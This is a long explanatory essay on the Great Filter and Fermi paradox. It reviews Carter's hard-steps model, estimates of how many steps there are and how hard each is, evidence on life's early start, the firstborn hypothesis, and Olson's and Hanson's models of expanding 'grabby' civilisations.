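If much of the Great Filter is behind us, life on Earth must have passed at least one very improbable step. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) found a way to look for such steps using the dates of events in Earth's history.

He began with a coincidence. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Evolution and the burning of a star are unrelated processes, so their timescales could easily have differed by many powers of ten. Carter considered three possibilities for how long evolution typically takes to produce intelligent observers:

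- **Much less than the Sun's lifetime.** We should then have appeared on a much younger Earth.
- **About the same.** This is possible, but it leaves the coincidence unexplained.
- **Much longer.** Most planets then never produce observers. The few that do must produce them before their star fails, and will probably do so late.

Carter chose the third, and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

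### The model

A hard step is a required evolutionary step whose expected waiting time is far longer than a planet's habitable life. Suppose a step has the same small chance of happening in every year, and an expected wait of a. The chance that it happens within a much shorter time T is about T/a. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them happen within T is

P ≈ T<sup>n</sup> / (n! × a<sub>1</sub> × a<sub>2</sub> × … × a<sub>n</sub>)

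We divide by n! (1 × 2 × … × n) because only one of the n! possible orders of the steps is correct. The chance of success, P, grows as T<sup>n</sup>, where T is the time available. With six hard steps, doubling T multiplies P by 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64. This gives long-lived planets a large advantage, which bears on whether we are early.

The model also predicts when the steps happen on planets where all of them do. Over a period much shorter than its expected wait, a hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment. On these planets, the steps are therefore scattered like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into the n waits and the time left after the last step, and each of these n + 1 pieces has the same average length, T/(n + 1).

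On planets that complete every hard step, the average time a step takes does not depend on its difficulty. Suppose a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and needs two steps, one with an expected wait of 100 billion years and the other of 10,000 billion. Only about one planet in 80,000 completes both. On those planets, each step takes 1.7 billion years on average, which leaves another 1.7 billion years of habitability. The harder step takes no longer than the other because planets where it took longer ran out of time to complete both.

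Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) show in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that the power law still holds under several complications. Easy steps and fixed delays only shorten T. A step that gets only one immediate try lowers P but doesn't change the power. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

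### Counting the steps

If the time left is typically T/(n + 1), we can estimate n by dividing T by the time left and subtracting one. In 1983 about half of the Sun's 10 billion years seemed to remain, which gives one step, and Carter allowed for one or two. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would make the Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) raised his estimate to between four and eight, with six perhaps the best fit, while Watson (2008) preferred four.

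Hanson and colleagues, who needed the number for a model of expanding civilisations, used a window of 5.4 billion years and two intervals:

| Interval | Length | Implied number of hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| From now until the Earth is unfit for complex life | 1.1 billion years | 5.4/1.1 − 1 = 3.9 |
| From a habitable Earth to the first life | 0.4 billion years | 5.4/0.4 − 1 = 12.5 |

The second interval could be anywhere from 0.2 billion years, which would imply about 26 steps, to 0.8 billion years, which would imply about 6. They took six as a middle estimate and considered anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

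These figures are weak because each comes from a single random interval. In Carter's model, the chance that a given interval is longer than x is (1 − x/T)<sup>n</sup>. With one hard step, the chance that 1.1 billion years or less would remain is 20%, and with 12 steps, the chance that at least 1.1 billion years would remain is still 6.5%. The time left therefore does little to narrow down the number of hard steps between one and 12.

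The inputs are uncertain too. Graham, Halevy and Abbot argue that the biosphere could last another 1.8 billion years, which would reduce the first estimate from 3.9 steps to 2.4. If the origin of life was easy, the 0.4 billion years before it cannot be used to estimate the number of hard steps. Any hard steps taken before life reached the Earth would add to the total. The calculation also assumes that hard steps exist, so it cannot be evidence that there were any.

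Researchers have tried to identify the steps as well as count them. The table compares Carter's 2007 list with the lists used in two later studies, one by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and one by Mills and colleagues.

| Candidate | Carter | Snyder-Beattie | Mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | yes | yes | yes |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | yes | no | yes |
| Complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes) | yes | yes | yes |
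| Sexual reproduction | yes | yes | no |
| Animals with many cells | yes | no | yes |
| Humans or human intelligence | yes | yes | yes |

The five steps on the last list are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap is at most about three times the shortest. This fits the model but is poor evidence for it. The model does not predict such regular spacing, because the gaps in any one history should vary by nearly as much as their average length. People also chose the candidates already knowing their dates.

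### Estimating the difficulty of each step

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the number of steps and estimated how hard each one was. In their main four-step case, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for 5.2 billion years in total. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence roughly now.

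They assumed that the expected wait for each step could be anywhere from about five minutes, roughly the time bacteria need to double, to 10<sup>19</sup> years, with every power of ten equally likely. They then applied Bayes' rule, with the dates as evidence, and counted only histories in which every step finished in time, since nobody would be present to observe the others.

| Chance that a planet like the Earth produces intelligence | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
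|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 18% | 0.03% |
| Above 10<sup>-12</sup> | 39% | 1.4% |
| Above 10<sup>-24</sup> | 71% | 11% |

By their count, the observable universe has about 10<sup>24</sup> stars. The last row therefore leaves an 89% probability that we should expect less than one case of intelligence among them.

The dates are good evidence against very short waits, because a step that took a billion years is unlikely to have an expected wait of a million years. But in Carter's model, once the expected wait is far longer than the Earth's habitable life, making it longer still does not change the predicted dates. An expected wait of 10<sup>12</sup> years fits the dates as well as one of 10<sup>19</sup>. The probability of extreme rarity therefore depends on how long a wait the prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing the dates) allows.

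Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how narrow the prior would have to be to reverse the result. With four steps, it would have to cap every expected wait at about 4 billion years to give even odds that intelligence has a better than 10% chance of evolving. They consider that cap unreasonable, because a step might depend on a rare combination of many separate events. Their argument resembles the one in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", which two of them co-wrote, and has the same weakness. Someone with good evidence that complex cells or language arise readily could reject the long waits from the start.

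Adding steps also makes the prior more pessimistic. The prior probability that intelligence has a better than 1% chance of arising is 42% with two steps and 18% with four. Finally, the result assumes that our own existence isn't evidence that intelligence is common, and some rules for reasoning about observers would reverse it.

### Whether the steps were really unique

Candidates for hard steps usually seem to have happened only once. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so biologists do not consider them improbable. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that a step can look unique for reasons other than improbability.

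A step in evolution may seem to have happened only once because its other instances died out. The ancestors of plants and many algae gained photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and many biologists treated this as a single event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* absorbed a different bacterium about 100 million years ago and now lives by photosynthesis too. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a second case.

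Alternatively, the first lineage to take a step may prevent others from following, by filling the available niche or changing the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the oxygen-free conditions in which life began. Humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, leaving only one species with humanlike intelligence.

Competition can explain why a step happened only once, but not why it took so long. Mills and colleagues suggest that environmental conditions caused the delay. The air held almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and complex cells and animals probably could not have evolved before then. People can live permanently only where there is at least 53–59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history had passed.

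This greatly changes Carter's calculation. If the window for humans opened 0.4 billion years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years, we arrived about a quarter of the way through it. If there were one hard step in that window, we would on average arrive halfway through. The timing of our arrival therefore gives no reason to think the last step was hard, although it does not show that it was easy.

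Carter discussed this objection in 2007. He agreed that a shorter window would reduce the number of hard steps, but thought it more plausible that oxygen rose because of life's own evolution, which would make the delay part of the hard steps. Mills and colleagues reply that the rise of oxygen may have needed only time once photosynthesis had evolved. They accept that a geological version of the hard-steps model would survive if the rise of oxygen was itself improbable.

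Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version in which the last two transitions could not happen until there was enough oxygen. Short waits became more probable, but they still found a probability of over 60% that intelligence had less than a one in 10<sup>12</sup> chance of arising. This result again depends on a prior that allows enormous waits.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. They still have to explain why the Earth took so much of its habitable lifetime to become suitable for humans. They suggest that other planets may have changed faster, which would make the Earth slow by comparison.

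Mills and colleagues describe the Great Filter as depending on hard steps, but only some versions of an early filter do. If they are right to doubt that the steps were hard, and planets like the Earth are common, then most candidates for an early filter are ruled out and the silence becomes harder to explain.

### What evidence would decide

Telescopes that can analyse the atmospheres of Earth-like planets could test some of the steps:

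| Finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Signs of life are rare | The origin of life is hard |
| Life is common but oxygen-rich air is rare | Photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard |
| Life is common, and older planets have more oxygen | Neither is hard |

None of these findings would show whether intelligence is a hard step. Mills and colleagues predict that technosignatures will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, but current searches would miss a civilisation like ours around almost any star.

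Geologists could establish how much oxygen each step required and when that much became available. Evidence that complex cells or animals appeared soon after conditions allowed would support the view of Mills and colleagues. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that biologists will be unable to explain the origins of life and of complex cells without very rare chance events, so finding a likely route to either would be evidence against their view.

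A second independent case of any step would be stronger evidence, because it would rule out extremely long waits. An earlier date would usually not be enough. Even if complex cells had appeared 3 billion years ago, the expected wait for them could still exceed 1,000 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also expect any life on Mars to share an ancestor with ours, so Martian microbes with a separate origin would contradict them.

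### Life's early start

Life appeared soon after the Earth became habitable. This doesn't necessarily mean that life begins easily, though many people take it as a sign that it does. Hanson (1998) argued in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that if the later steps are slow, life has to start early on any planet that produces observers, even if it rarely starts elsewhere.

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allowed for this effect and still found evidence that life starts quickly ("abiogenesis" is the origin of life from non-living matter). He compared the hypothesis that life usually starts fast on a planet like the Earth with the hypothesis that it usually starts slowly. With the usual dates, the evidence favours a fast start by at least

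T/(2t)

where T is the length of the habitable window and t is the time from its opening to the first evidence of life. The same formula follows from Carter's model. If the origin of life and the rise of intelligence are both hard, the probability of life starting within t and intelligence arriving now is proportional to 2t/T<sup>2</sup>. If only intelligence is hard, it is proportional to 1/T. Dividing the second by the first gives T/(2t).

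Kipping took T as 5.3 billion years, starting when the oceans formed 4.4 billion years ago.

| Evidence of life | Date | Minimum odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|
| Fossils of microbial mats | 3.7 billion years ago | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes | 4.1 billion years ago | 8.7 to 1 |
| Genetic dating of the last common ancestor of all life | 4.2 billion years ago | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence, and only the odds in the last row are that high. Kipping found that they stay above 10 to 1 for any plausible length of the habitable window, but he warns that the genetic date is a recent estimate and may turn out to be wrong.

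The minimum also depends on his choice to treat everything after the origin of life as one process. If four hard steps followed, the same reasoning would give only about 5.6 to 1. Someone who believes in several later hard steps should therefore infer less from life's early start.

The implications of these odds depend on how likely a fast start seemed beforehand. Sandberg and colleagues' model started with roughly even chances that life is on nearly all suitable planets or on almost none. Odds of 13 to 1 would raise the probability of a fast start from 50% to 93%, but from 1% to only about 12%.

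*Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) had already found that estimates of how readily life starts, when based on its early start on Earth, depend mostly on the prior. An earlier analysis had concluded with 95% confidence that life starts on more than 13% of suitable planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008) disputed this, finding that the early start was compatible with life having begun only once in the history of the universe. The 13% figure came largely from a prior that unintentionally favoured high rates.

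The reason is that very low rates still predict an early start reasonably well, once we take into account that life had to begin before now. Suppose life begins at a rate λ per billion years, and that it appeared on Earth after 0.5 of the 4.5 billion years so far. The probability density for that date is

λe<sup>−0.5λ</sup> / (1 − e<sup>−4.5λ</sup>)

The best-fitting rate, about two origins per billion years, gives a value of 0.74. As the rate λ falls towards zero, the value levels off at 0.22. The best-fitting rate therefore predicts the date only about 3.3 times as well as a rate of one origin in 10<sup>50</sup> years.

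Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show that Brewer's formula and a simplified version of Kipping's are compatible. Kipping's formula also uses our late arrival as evidence. The paper adds a term for the fact that anyone exists, but this term counts strongly only against rates so low that life would probably have begun nowhere.

Kipping notes that a fast start on Earth-like planets would not make life common, because such planets may be rare. A fast start would not make intelligence common either. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed life to have begun almost instantly, they still found only a 16% probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1% chance of producing complex cells in time. If life starts quickly wherever it can, any early filter must be either the scarcity of suitable planets or a step after the first cells.

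## What it means to be first

Civilisations might be scarce today only because it is still early. According to the firstborn hypothesis, nobody has filled the galaxy because humanity is the first technological species to arise. Writers on the subject often run together four different claims:

- We are first in the galaxy: no other civilisation arose in the Milky Way before ours.
- We are first in our past light cone, which is everything that happened near enough and long enough ago for its light to have reached us by now.
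- We are early: ours comes before most of the civilisations that will ever exist.
- We are alone now: no other civilisation exists anywhere at present.

Exactly one claim in each row of the table below is true. If there is only one other civilisation, no more will ever arise, so we are the second of two.

| Other civilisations | First in the galaxy | First in our past light cone | Early | Alone now |
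|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arose 3 billion years ago in a galaxy a billion light-years away, and still exists | yes | no | no | no |
| One arose 10,000 years ago in our galaxy, 50,000 light-years away, and still exists | no | yes | no | no |
| Ten arose in our galaxy long ago, one still exists, and thousands will follow us | no | no | yes | no |
| One arose in our galaxy 2 billion years ago and died out | no | no | no | yes |

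### Why nobody came sooner

If μ is the expected number of civilisations that arose in the galaxy before ours, the chance that none did is e<sup>−μ</sup>. Suppose one arises every million years on average, and this has been possible for 5 billion years. Then μ is 5,000, and we are almost certainly not the first.

We could have a good chance of being first either because civilisations are rare or because none could arise until recently. If one arises only once every 10 billion years, the expected number of earlier civilisations, μ, is 0.5 and our chance of being first is 61%. The chance is the same if one arises every million years but none could arise until 500,000 years ago. Rarity is the same explanation as an early filter. Delay is a separate explanation, and it needs a cause that prevented civilisations from arising anywhere in the galaxy until almost the present.

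How rare civilisations must be for us to be first depends on the region. Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, estimate that the Milky Way has about a billion Earth-like planets. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, estimate that our past light cone contains around 10<sup>18</sup> habitable Earths. Without a delay, being first therefore requires odds per planet of about one in a billion for the galaxy and closer to one in 10<sup>18</sup> for the past light cone. Behroozi and Peeples calculate that if our galaxy contained even one other civilisation today, the Earth would probably be at least the ten billionth planet in the observable universe to have produced one.

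### Many planets are older than the Earth

The simplest reason for a delay would be that the universe has only recently become habitable. Rocky planets need elements heavier than helium, which astronomers call metals, and earlier stars had to make them.

In *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* (2001), Lineweaver estimated how long this took. He assumed that stars with less than about a tenth of the Sun's share of metals have no Earth-like planets, and that above this level the chance of forming one rises in proportion to the share of metals. But metal-rich stars are also more likely to have giant planets that migrate inwards and destroy any Earth-like ones. From 32 stars with such giants, he calculated that about 5% of stars with the Sun's share of metals have them, compared with more than 95% of stars with over two and a half times that share.

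Lineweaver combined these chances with the history of star formation and the build-up of metals. He found that Earth-like planets began to form about 1.5 billion years after the first stars, and that 74% (± 9 percentage points) of those around Sun-like stars are older than the Earth. Behroozi and Peeples, who assumed that metals make no difference, found that 80% of existing Earth-like planets formed before ours.

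The star Kepler-444 provides direct evidence that rocky planets formed early. Campante, Barclay and colleagues (2015), in *An ancient extrasolar system with five sub-Earth-size planets*, used the star's oscillations to measure its age as 11.2 billion years, give or take a billion. The star has only about a fifth of the Sun's proportion of iron, yet it has five planets between Mercury and Venus in size. These planets are unlikely to host life because they must be far too hot for liquid water. They circle the star in 3 to 10 days, according to Mills and Fabrycky (2017) in *Mass, Density, and Formation Constraints in the Compact, Sub-Earth Kepler-444 System*, while Mercury takes 88 days to circle the Sun.

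Kipping adds the Earth's 4.5 billion years of evolution to the date when Kepler-444's planets formed, and finds that a technological species could have arisen 6.5 billion years ago. That is enough time to cross the galaxy 650 times at 1% of light speed. He considers this date conservative, since Kepler-444 is unlikely to be the oldest rocky system and humans are unlikely to have evolved in the shortest possible time. But if evolution on Earth was unusually fast, few of the older planets would have produced a technological species by then. The old planets show that a shortage of metals did not delay the appearance of civilisations, but civilisations may still be rare.

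### Most planets are still to come

Behroozi and Peeples also estimated how many Earth-like planets have yet to form. They assumed that planets form in step with stars, and counted those whose size and orbital period are within a factor of 2.7 of the Earth's. When the Earth formed, 8% of the gas available to galaxies had become stars. If the rest cools and forms stars, the Earth will have formed before at least 92% of all similar planets. That would mean that out of every 100, about 8 formed before the Earth, 2 have formed since, and 90 are still to come, most of them 100 billion to a trillion years from now. The Milky Way and its neighbour Andromeda have used up more of their gas, so in the galaxy they will form when they merge, the Earth will have formed before only 61% of similar planets.

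The Earth formed late compared with other existing planets, but this is weak evidence about habitability. Humans appeared 4.6 billion years after the Earth formed, while the Milky Way needs about 20 billion years to double its mass of stars. If we had evolved much more slowly, many younger planets would have formed, and the Earth would look old by comparison.

Being first would not make us the only civilisation there will ever be. Suppose that N civilisations will ever arise and that the Earth's is the first. The probability of the Earth's place in the sequence is proportional to

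N × 0.92<sup>N−1</sup>

Behroozi and Peeples used a prior that gave each tenfold range of N equal weight. They found at most an 8% chance that N is 1, and an average N of 12.5. But the Earth's date contributes little to this result. Over the range they considered, 1 to 1,000, their prior alone gives N = 1 only about a 13% chance. The Earth's date is only about five times as likely if N is 12, the best-fitting value, as it is if N is 1.

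### Small stars last much longer

Behroozi and Peeples counted only stars with 0.6 to 1.4 times the Sun's mass. About three-quarters of stars are red dwarfs, which are too small to be included in that count. The smallest red dwarfs will burn for about 10 trillion years, a thousand times as long as the Sun.

Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, calculated when living planets should be most common. They assumed that stars of every mass are equally likely to have a habitable planet with life, and counted the stars still burning at each date. If only stars close to the Sun's mass are included, the peak is now. If stars down to a quarter of the Sun's mass are included, the peak comes about 100 times later. If all stars are included, it comes about 10 trillion years from now, and the present falls within the first 0.1% of the distribution.

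The calculation leaves out the time life takes to evolve, and including it would move the peak even later. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, has only 0.12 times the Sun's mass, so finding life around it would strengthen the case that we are early.

### Adding the hard steps

Hanson and colleagues combined star formation and planet lifetimes with the hard-steps rule, under which a planet's chance of success grows as T<sup>n</sup>. The chance that advanced life appears at date t is then proportional to

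∫ (t − b)<sup>n−1</sup> × ρ(b) × S(t − b) db

Here b is the date a star forms, so t − b is the age of its planets. Suitable stars form at rate ρ, and S is the share of planets that remain habitable at a given age. The integral adds up the contributions of all stars formed before t.

From this they conclude that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. The table shows the share that their formula places before today. It uses their central settings, in which the formation of suitable stars peaks 12 billion years after the Big Bang.

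| Hard steps | Cap of 5 billion years | 10 billion | 20 billion | 50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 29% | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 29% | 15% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 25% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

The abstract's claim holds for the 50-billion-year cap but is too strong for shorter ones. With six hard steps and a cap of 10 billion years, about 91% of advanced life appears after today. The body of the paper is more careful, stating only that less than 10.6% appears before today in this case. With a cap of 5 billion years, close to the Earth's habitable life, our date is unremarkable.

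The result also depends on the hard steps, which Mills, Macalady and colleagues dispute. But if planets can stay habitable for over a trillion years, the share arising before today is below 1% even with one hard step, unless small stars are much less suitable than large ones. How long planets stay habitable therefore matters at least as much as the number of hard steps.

Hanson and colleagues argue that we appeared early in the universe's history because expanding civilisations will eventually take the space where later ones could have arisen. Two rival explanations don't depend on other civilisations. Small stars may be unsuitable for life, or explosions may have prevented complex life until recently.

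### Whether small stars are habitable

Kipping (2021), in *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, asked why we do not orbit a red dwarf. By his estimate, red dwarfs outnumber Sun-like stars by about 5 to 1 and last about 20 times as long on average. He treated the whole path to intelligence as one random process with rate λ, so a planet habitable for time T produces intelligence with probability 1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>.

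If intelligence arises quickly, nearly every habitable planet has time to produce it, and red dwarfs host more intelligent species than Sun-like stars only because they are more common. About one intelligent species in six then arises around a Sun-like star. If intelligence arises slowly, the longer lives of red dwarfs also give their planets a better chance, and the figure falls to about one in 100. A quick origin would make it less surprising that we orbit a Sun-like star, but more surprising that we have detected no one else. If intelligence requires three hard steps, a lifetime 20 times as long multiplies a planet's chance by 20<sup>3</sup>, or 8,000, and intelligent species around red dwarfs would outnumber those around Sun-like stars by about 40,000 to 1.

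We might be an unusual case. Otherwise, Kipping suggests that intelligence arises on red-dwarf planets at no more than 1% of the rate elsewhere, that such planets stay habitable for less than a fifth as long as those of Sun-like stars, or that few red dwarfs have suitable planets. Planets around red dwarfs may have one side always facing the star, and flares may strip away their air. Red dwarfs are also much brighter for up to the first 2.5 billion years of their lives, which could leave their planets too hot for life.

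Researchers disagree about how surprising our position is. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf (2017), in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star*, consider it only a slight statistical anomaly. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) combines our star type with our early date and concludes that red dwarfs are unlikely to host observers like us. Brewer and colleagues point out that such reasoning is limited because our own case provides evidence about how many observers live around Sun-like stars and when they appear there, but little about when observers appear around red dwarfs, unless we assume that the two timings are related.

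Excluding red dwarfs would not be enough to explain why we appeared so early. Under Loeb and colleagues' formula for stellar lifetimes, a star with 0.6 times the Sun's mass lasts about 45 billion years. If its planets stayed habitable throughout, the cap would be close to 50 billion years. With that cap and three hard steps, only about 0.3% of advanced life would appear before today. Hanson and colleagues also found that giving small stars much less weight was not enough. They add that excluding these stars because their planets differ from the Earth assumes that advanced life must follow a path like ours, whereas ocean-covered worlds might avoid most of the difficulties.

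A better explanation is that planets become uninhabitable before their stars die. *Solar Hegemony* suggests that this may happen to red-dwarf planets when their geological activity stops. If it happened to all planets within 5 to 10 billion years, we would not be remarkably early, however long the stars lasted. Astronomers could test this by looking for oxygen and methane together in the atmospheres of planets around small stars. Finding both on many planets older than 10 billion years would count strongly against the explanation.

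### Whether explosions held life back

Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts were more common when the galaxy was young. The astronomers Milan Ćirković and Branislav Vukotić proposed in 2008 that these explosions kept resetting the evolution of complex life until they became rare enough for it to spread through the galaxy. The firstborn hypothesis depends on a galaxy-wide delay of this kind.

However, the delay would have to end suddenly. Suppose the explosions became less frequent and 1,000 civilisations then arose at random times over the next billion years, or one every million years on average. If the earliest sent out probes that took 10 million years to cross the galaxy, only about the first ten civilisations, or 1%, would arise before the probes had crossed it. For us to have a good chance of being among them, most of the galaxy's planets would have to recover within a few tens of millions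 of years of each other. A gamma-ray burst affects only part of the galaxy, so different regions should recover at different times. Such explosions also do much less damage to simple life, so life on many planets might not have to start again.

Explosions may explain why nobody came before us, but they make our early place among all civilisations harder to explain, because ruling out many early civilisations leaves a larger share in the future. Hanson and colleagues represent this effect by moving the peak in the formation of suitable stars from 4 billion to 12 billion years after the Big Bang. With six hard steps and a 10-billion-year cap, this reduces the share of advanced life that appears before today from nearly half to 9%. With three steps and a 50-billion-year cap, the share falls from about 2% to 0.3%.

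## Models in which expanding civilisations set a deadline

Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by proposing that most later civilisations will never arise. Suppose expanding civilisations eventually occupy every galaxy, and no species like us can evolve in a galaxy they occupy. Every species that sees an empty sky must then have arisen before the expansion reached it.

If a region of space could produce 1,000 civilisations over all time and ours were the tenth, we would be among the first 1%. But if an expanding civilisation filled the region just after the twentieth appeared, the other 980 would never arise, and ours would fall in the middle of the 20 that did.

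### Crossing between galaxies

If civilisations stopped at the edge of their own galaxy, the deadline would apply only in galaxies that had produced an expanding civilisation. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg argued that travel between galaxies is relatively simple for a civilisation that already spans the stars. They calculated that launching probes to the entire reachable universe would take only modest amounts of energy and resources. The science news site SciTechDaily quoted a statement about the paper that called Fermi's question tougher "by a factor of billions". If civilisations stay at home by choice, the universality requirement means that every civilisation in billions of galaxies must have made that choice, rather than only those in our own.

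The physicist S. Jay Olson gives a further reason to expect expansion between galaxies. A civilisation that has filled its own galaxy can travel between stars, has no basic objection to expanding, and values distant resources. If it has self-replicating probes, a launch from any one of its 100 billion or so star systems would be enough to continue the expansion. Olson's conclusions hold if about one in ten such civilisations goes on to other galaxies, but he says they would need revision if only one in 1,000 did.

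### Olson's model

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, compared the process to a change of phase, such as water boiling. Bubbles appear at random points, grow, and merge until they fill the whole volume. The share of space still empty at time t is

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) × V(t′, t) dt′)

Here f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilisations arise per unit of volume at an earlier time t′, and V is the volume each has filled by time t. The integral gives the average number of civilisations whose expansion would have covered a random point. If that average is 2, the chance that none has covered the point is e<sup>−2</sup>, about 14%.

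In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), Olson used this to work out when species like ours should appear. Civilisations that find their own galaxy untouched arise at a rate proportional to f(t) × g(t). While g is close to 1, expansion barely affects this rate. As g falls towards zero, such civilisations stop appearing, however many habitable planets remain.

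Olson could not measure how often expanding civilisations appear, so he inferred the rate from when humanity arrived. He looked for the rate that would put humanity at the average arrival time, or one or two standard deviations later. A typical result was one new expanding civilisation per billion years in a sphere with a radius of 5 billion light-years, which holds perhaps a hundred million large galaxies.

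### Why a fast expansion is hard to see coming

Light from an expanding civilisation always arrives before its probes do, but fast probes follow close behind. If the civilisation starts D light-years away and expands at a fraction v of light speed, its light takes D years to reach us and its probes take D/v years. The warning time, leaving aside the expansion of the universe, is

D × (1/v − 1)

If a civilisation a billion light-years away expands towards us at a tenth of light speed, the first light from its expansion reaches us 9 billion years before the civilisation does. At nine-tenths of light speed, the gap is only about 110 million years. Observers can see the expansion approaching only if they live during that gap.

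The same effect limits where a visible civilisation could have started. For an expansion that began on a given date, a share v<sup>3</sup> of the starting points from which we could see it today are so close that its probes would already be here. This share is 0.1% at a tenth of light speed and 73% at nine-tenths. Since we are here and our galaxy looks untouched, no expansion can have started in those places.

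Faster civilisations also need fewer births to fill the universe, because the volume each one covers grows with the cube of its speed. Together, the two effects make the expected number of visible civilisations proportional to 1/v<sup>3</sup> − 1. Olson's results follow this rule closely. The table shows the average number of expanding civilisations visible to telescopes of unlimited range in his model where gamma-ray bursts sometimes set life back.

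| Speed (share of light speed) | Humanity at the average date | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 520 | 1,800 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 19 | 67 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

If humanity arrived at the average date and other civilisations expand at half light speed, there is a 67% chance that we could see none of them, however good our telescopes. In nearly all of Olson's 81 scenarios, astronomers would have to look at least 250 million light-years away to expect to see one. The G-HAT survey found no galaxy-wide civilisation among 100,000 nearby galaxies, roughly as he would predict.

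Observers get even less warning if an expanding civilisation takes time to change the places it reaches. In one of Olson's examples, probes travel at 94% of light speed, and visible changes follow 800 million years after the probes arrive. The universe today would be 98.8% full, but observers in only 2.5% of the remaining empty space could see any sign of the expansion.

### The grabby model

Hanson and colleagues developed a similar model in 2021. In a blog post, *Hail S. Jay Olson*, Hanson acknowledged that his group had not known of Olson's work and had fitted two of their three parameters in nearly the same way as he had.

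Hanson and colleagues define a grabby civilisation as a loud civilisation whose regions can no longer give rise to observers like us. In their model, all grabby civilisations expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and keep them unless another grabby civilisation takes over. The chance that one has arisen at a given place by time t after the Big Bang is proportional to (t/k)<sup>n</sup>, unless another has already taken that place. To simulate this, Hanson and colleagues scattered possible births at random through space and time, then deleted every birth that fell inside an earlier civilisation's region.

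They set the power n to about six, their estimate of the number of hard steps. The chance of a birth then rises steeply with time, so births crowd into a fairly short period before the space runs out. A higher n shortens that period, leaving each civilisation with less space and a shorter wait before it meets its neighbours.

The constant k sets the birth rate, and they fitted it to today's date. They assumed that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about 10 million years, and that our place and time are typical of those where grabby civilisations begin. Today's date can then be treated as a random draw from the dates when grabby civilisations begin. If we knew that half of them began before today, for example, we could calculate k. We do not know the fraction, so they treated every value as equally likely. This fixes the birth rate to within about a factor of two if n is at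 least 3.

Hanson and colleagues infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. If any were visible, the regions they control would usually look much larger than the full Moon, so we could hardly have missed them. Speeds below a third of light speed fit this poorly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half of light speed. Even half does not fit well, because in their results for that speed and six hard steps, at least three-quarters of new grabby civilisations can already see another.

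Changing the expansion speed changes the distances in the model but not the dates. At half the speed, civilisations start half as far apart, and the pattern is otherwise the same. The power and our date therefore determine how much of the universe is occupied, and the speed determines how many civilisations occupy it.

From these fits, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations now hold 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they should meet another grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If they stay at home, that should take roughly twice as long.

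The 40–50% figure is an average, and outcomes vary widely around it, as two of their scenarios show. Each range covers the middle half of outcomes.

| | Six hard steps, half light speed | Twelve hard steps, three-quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the universe held when a grabby civilisation arises | 17–68% | 19–71% |
| Wait before it meets another | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |

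### How rarely quiet civilisations turn loud

Hanson and colleagues assume that every grabby civilisation begins as a quiet one, and that one in every R quiet civilisations becomes grabby. If grabby civilisations are as rare as the model implies, R must be very large for quiet ones to be common. The next table gives figures from Hanson and colleagues for six hard steps and expansion near light speed.

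| To expect one other quiet civilisation | R must be more than about |
|---|---|
| Active at a place and time whose light is reaching us now | 1,000 |
| At any time in our galaxy's past | 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10 million |

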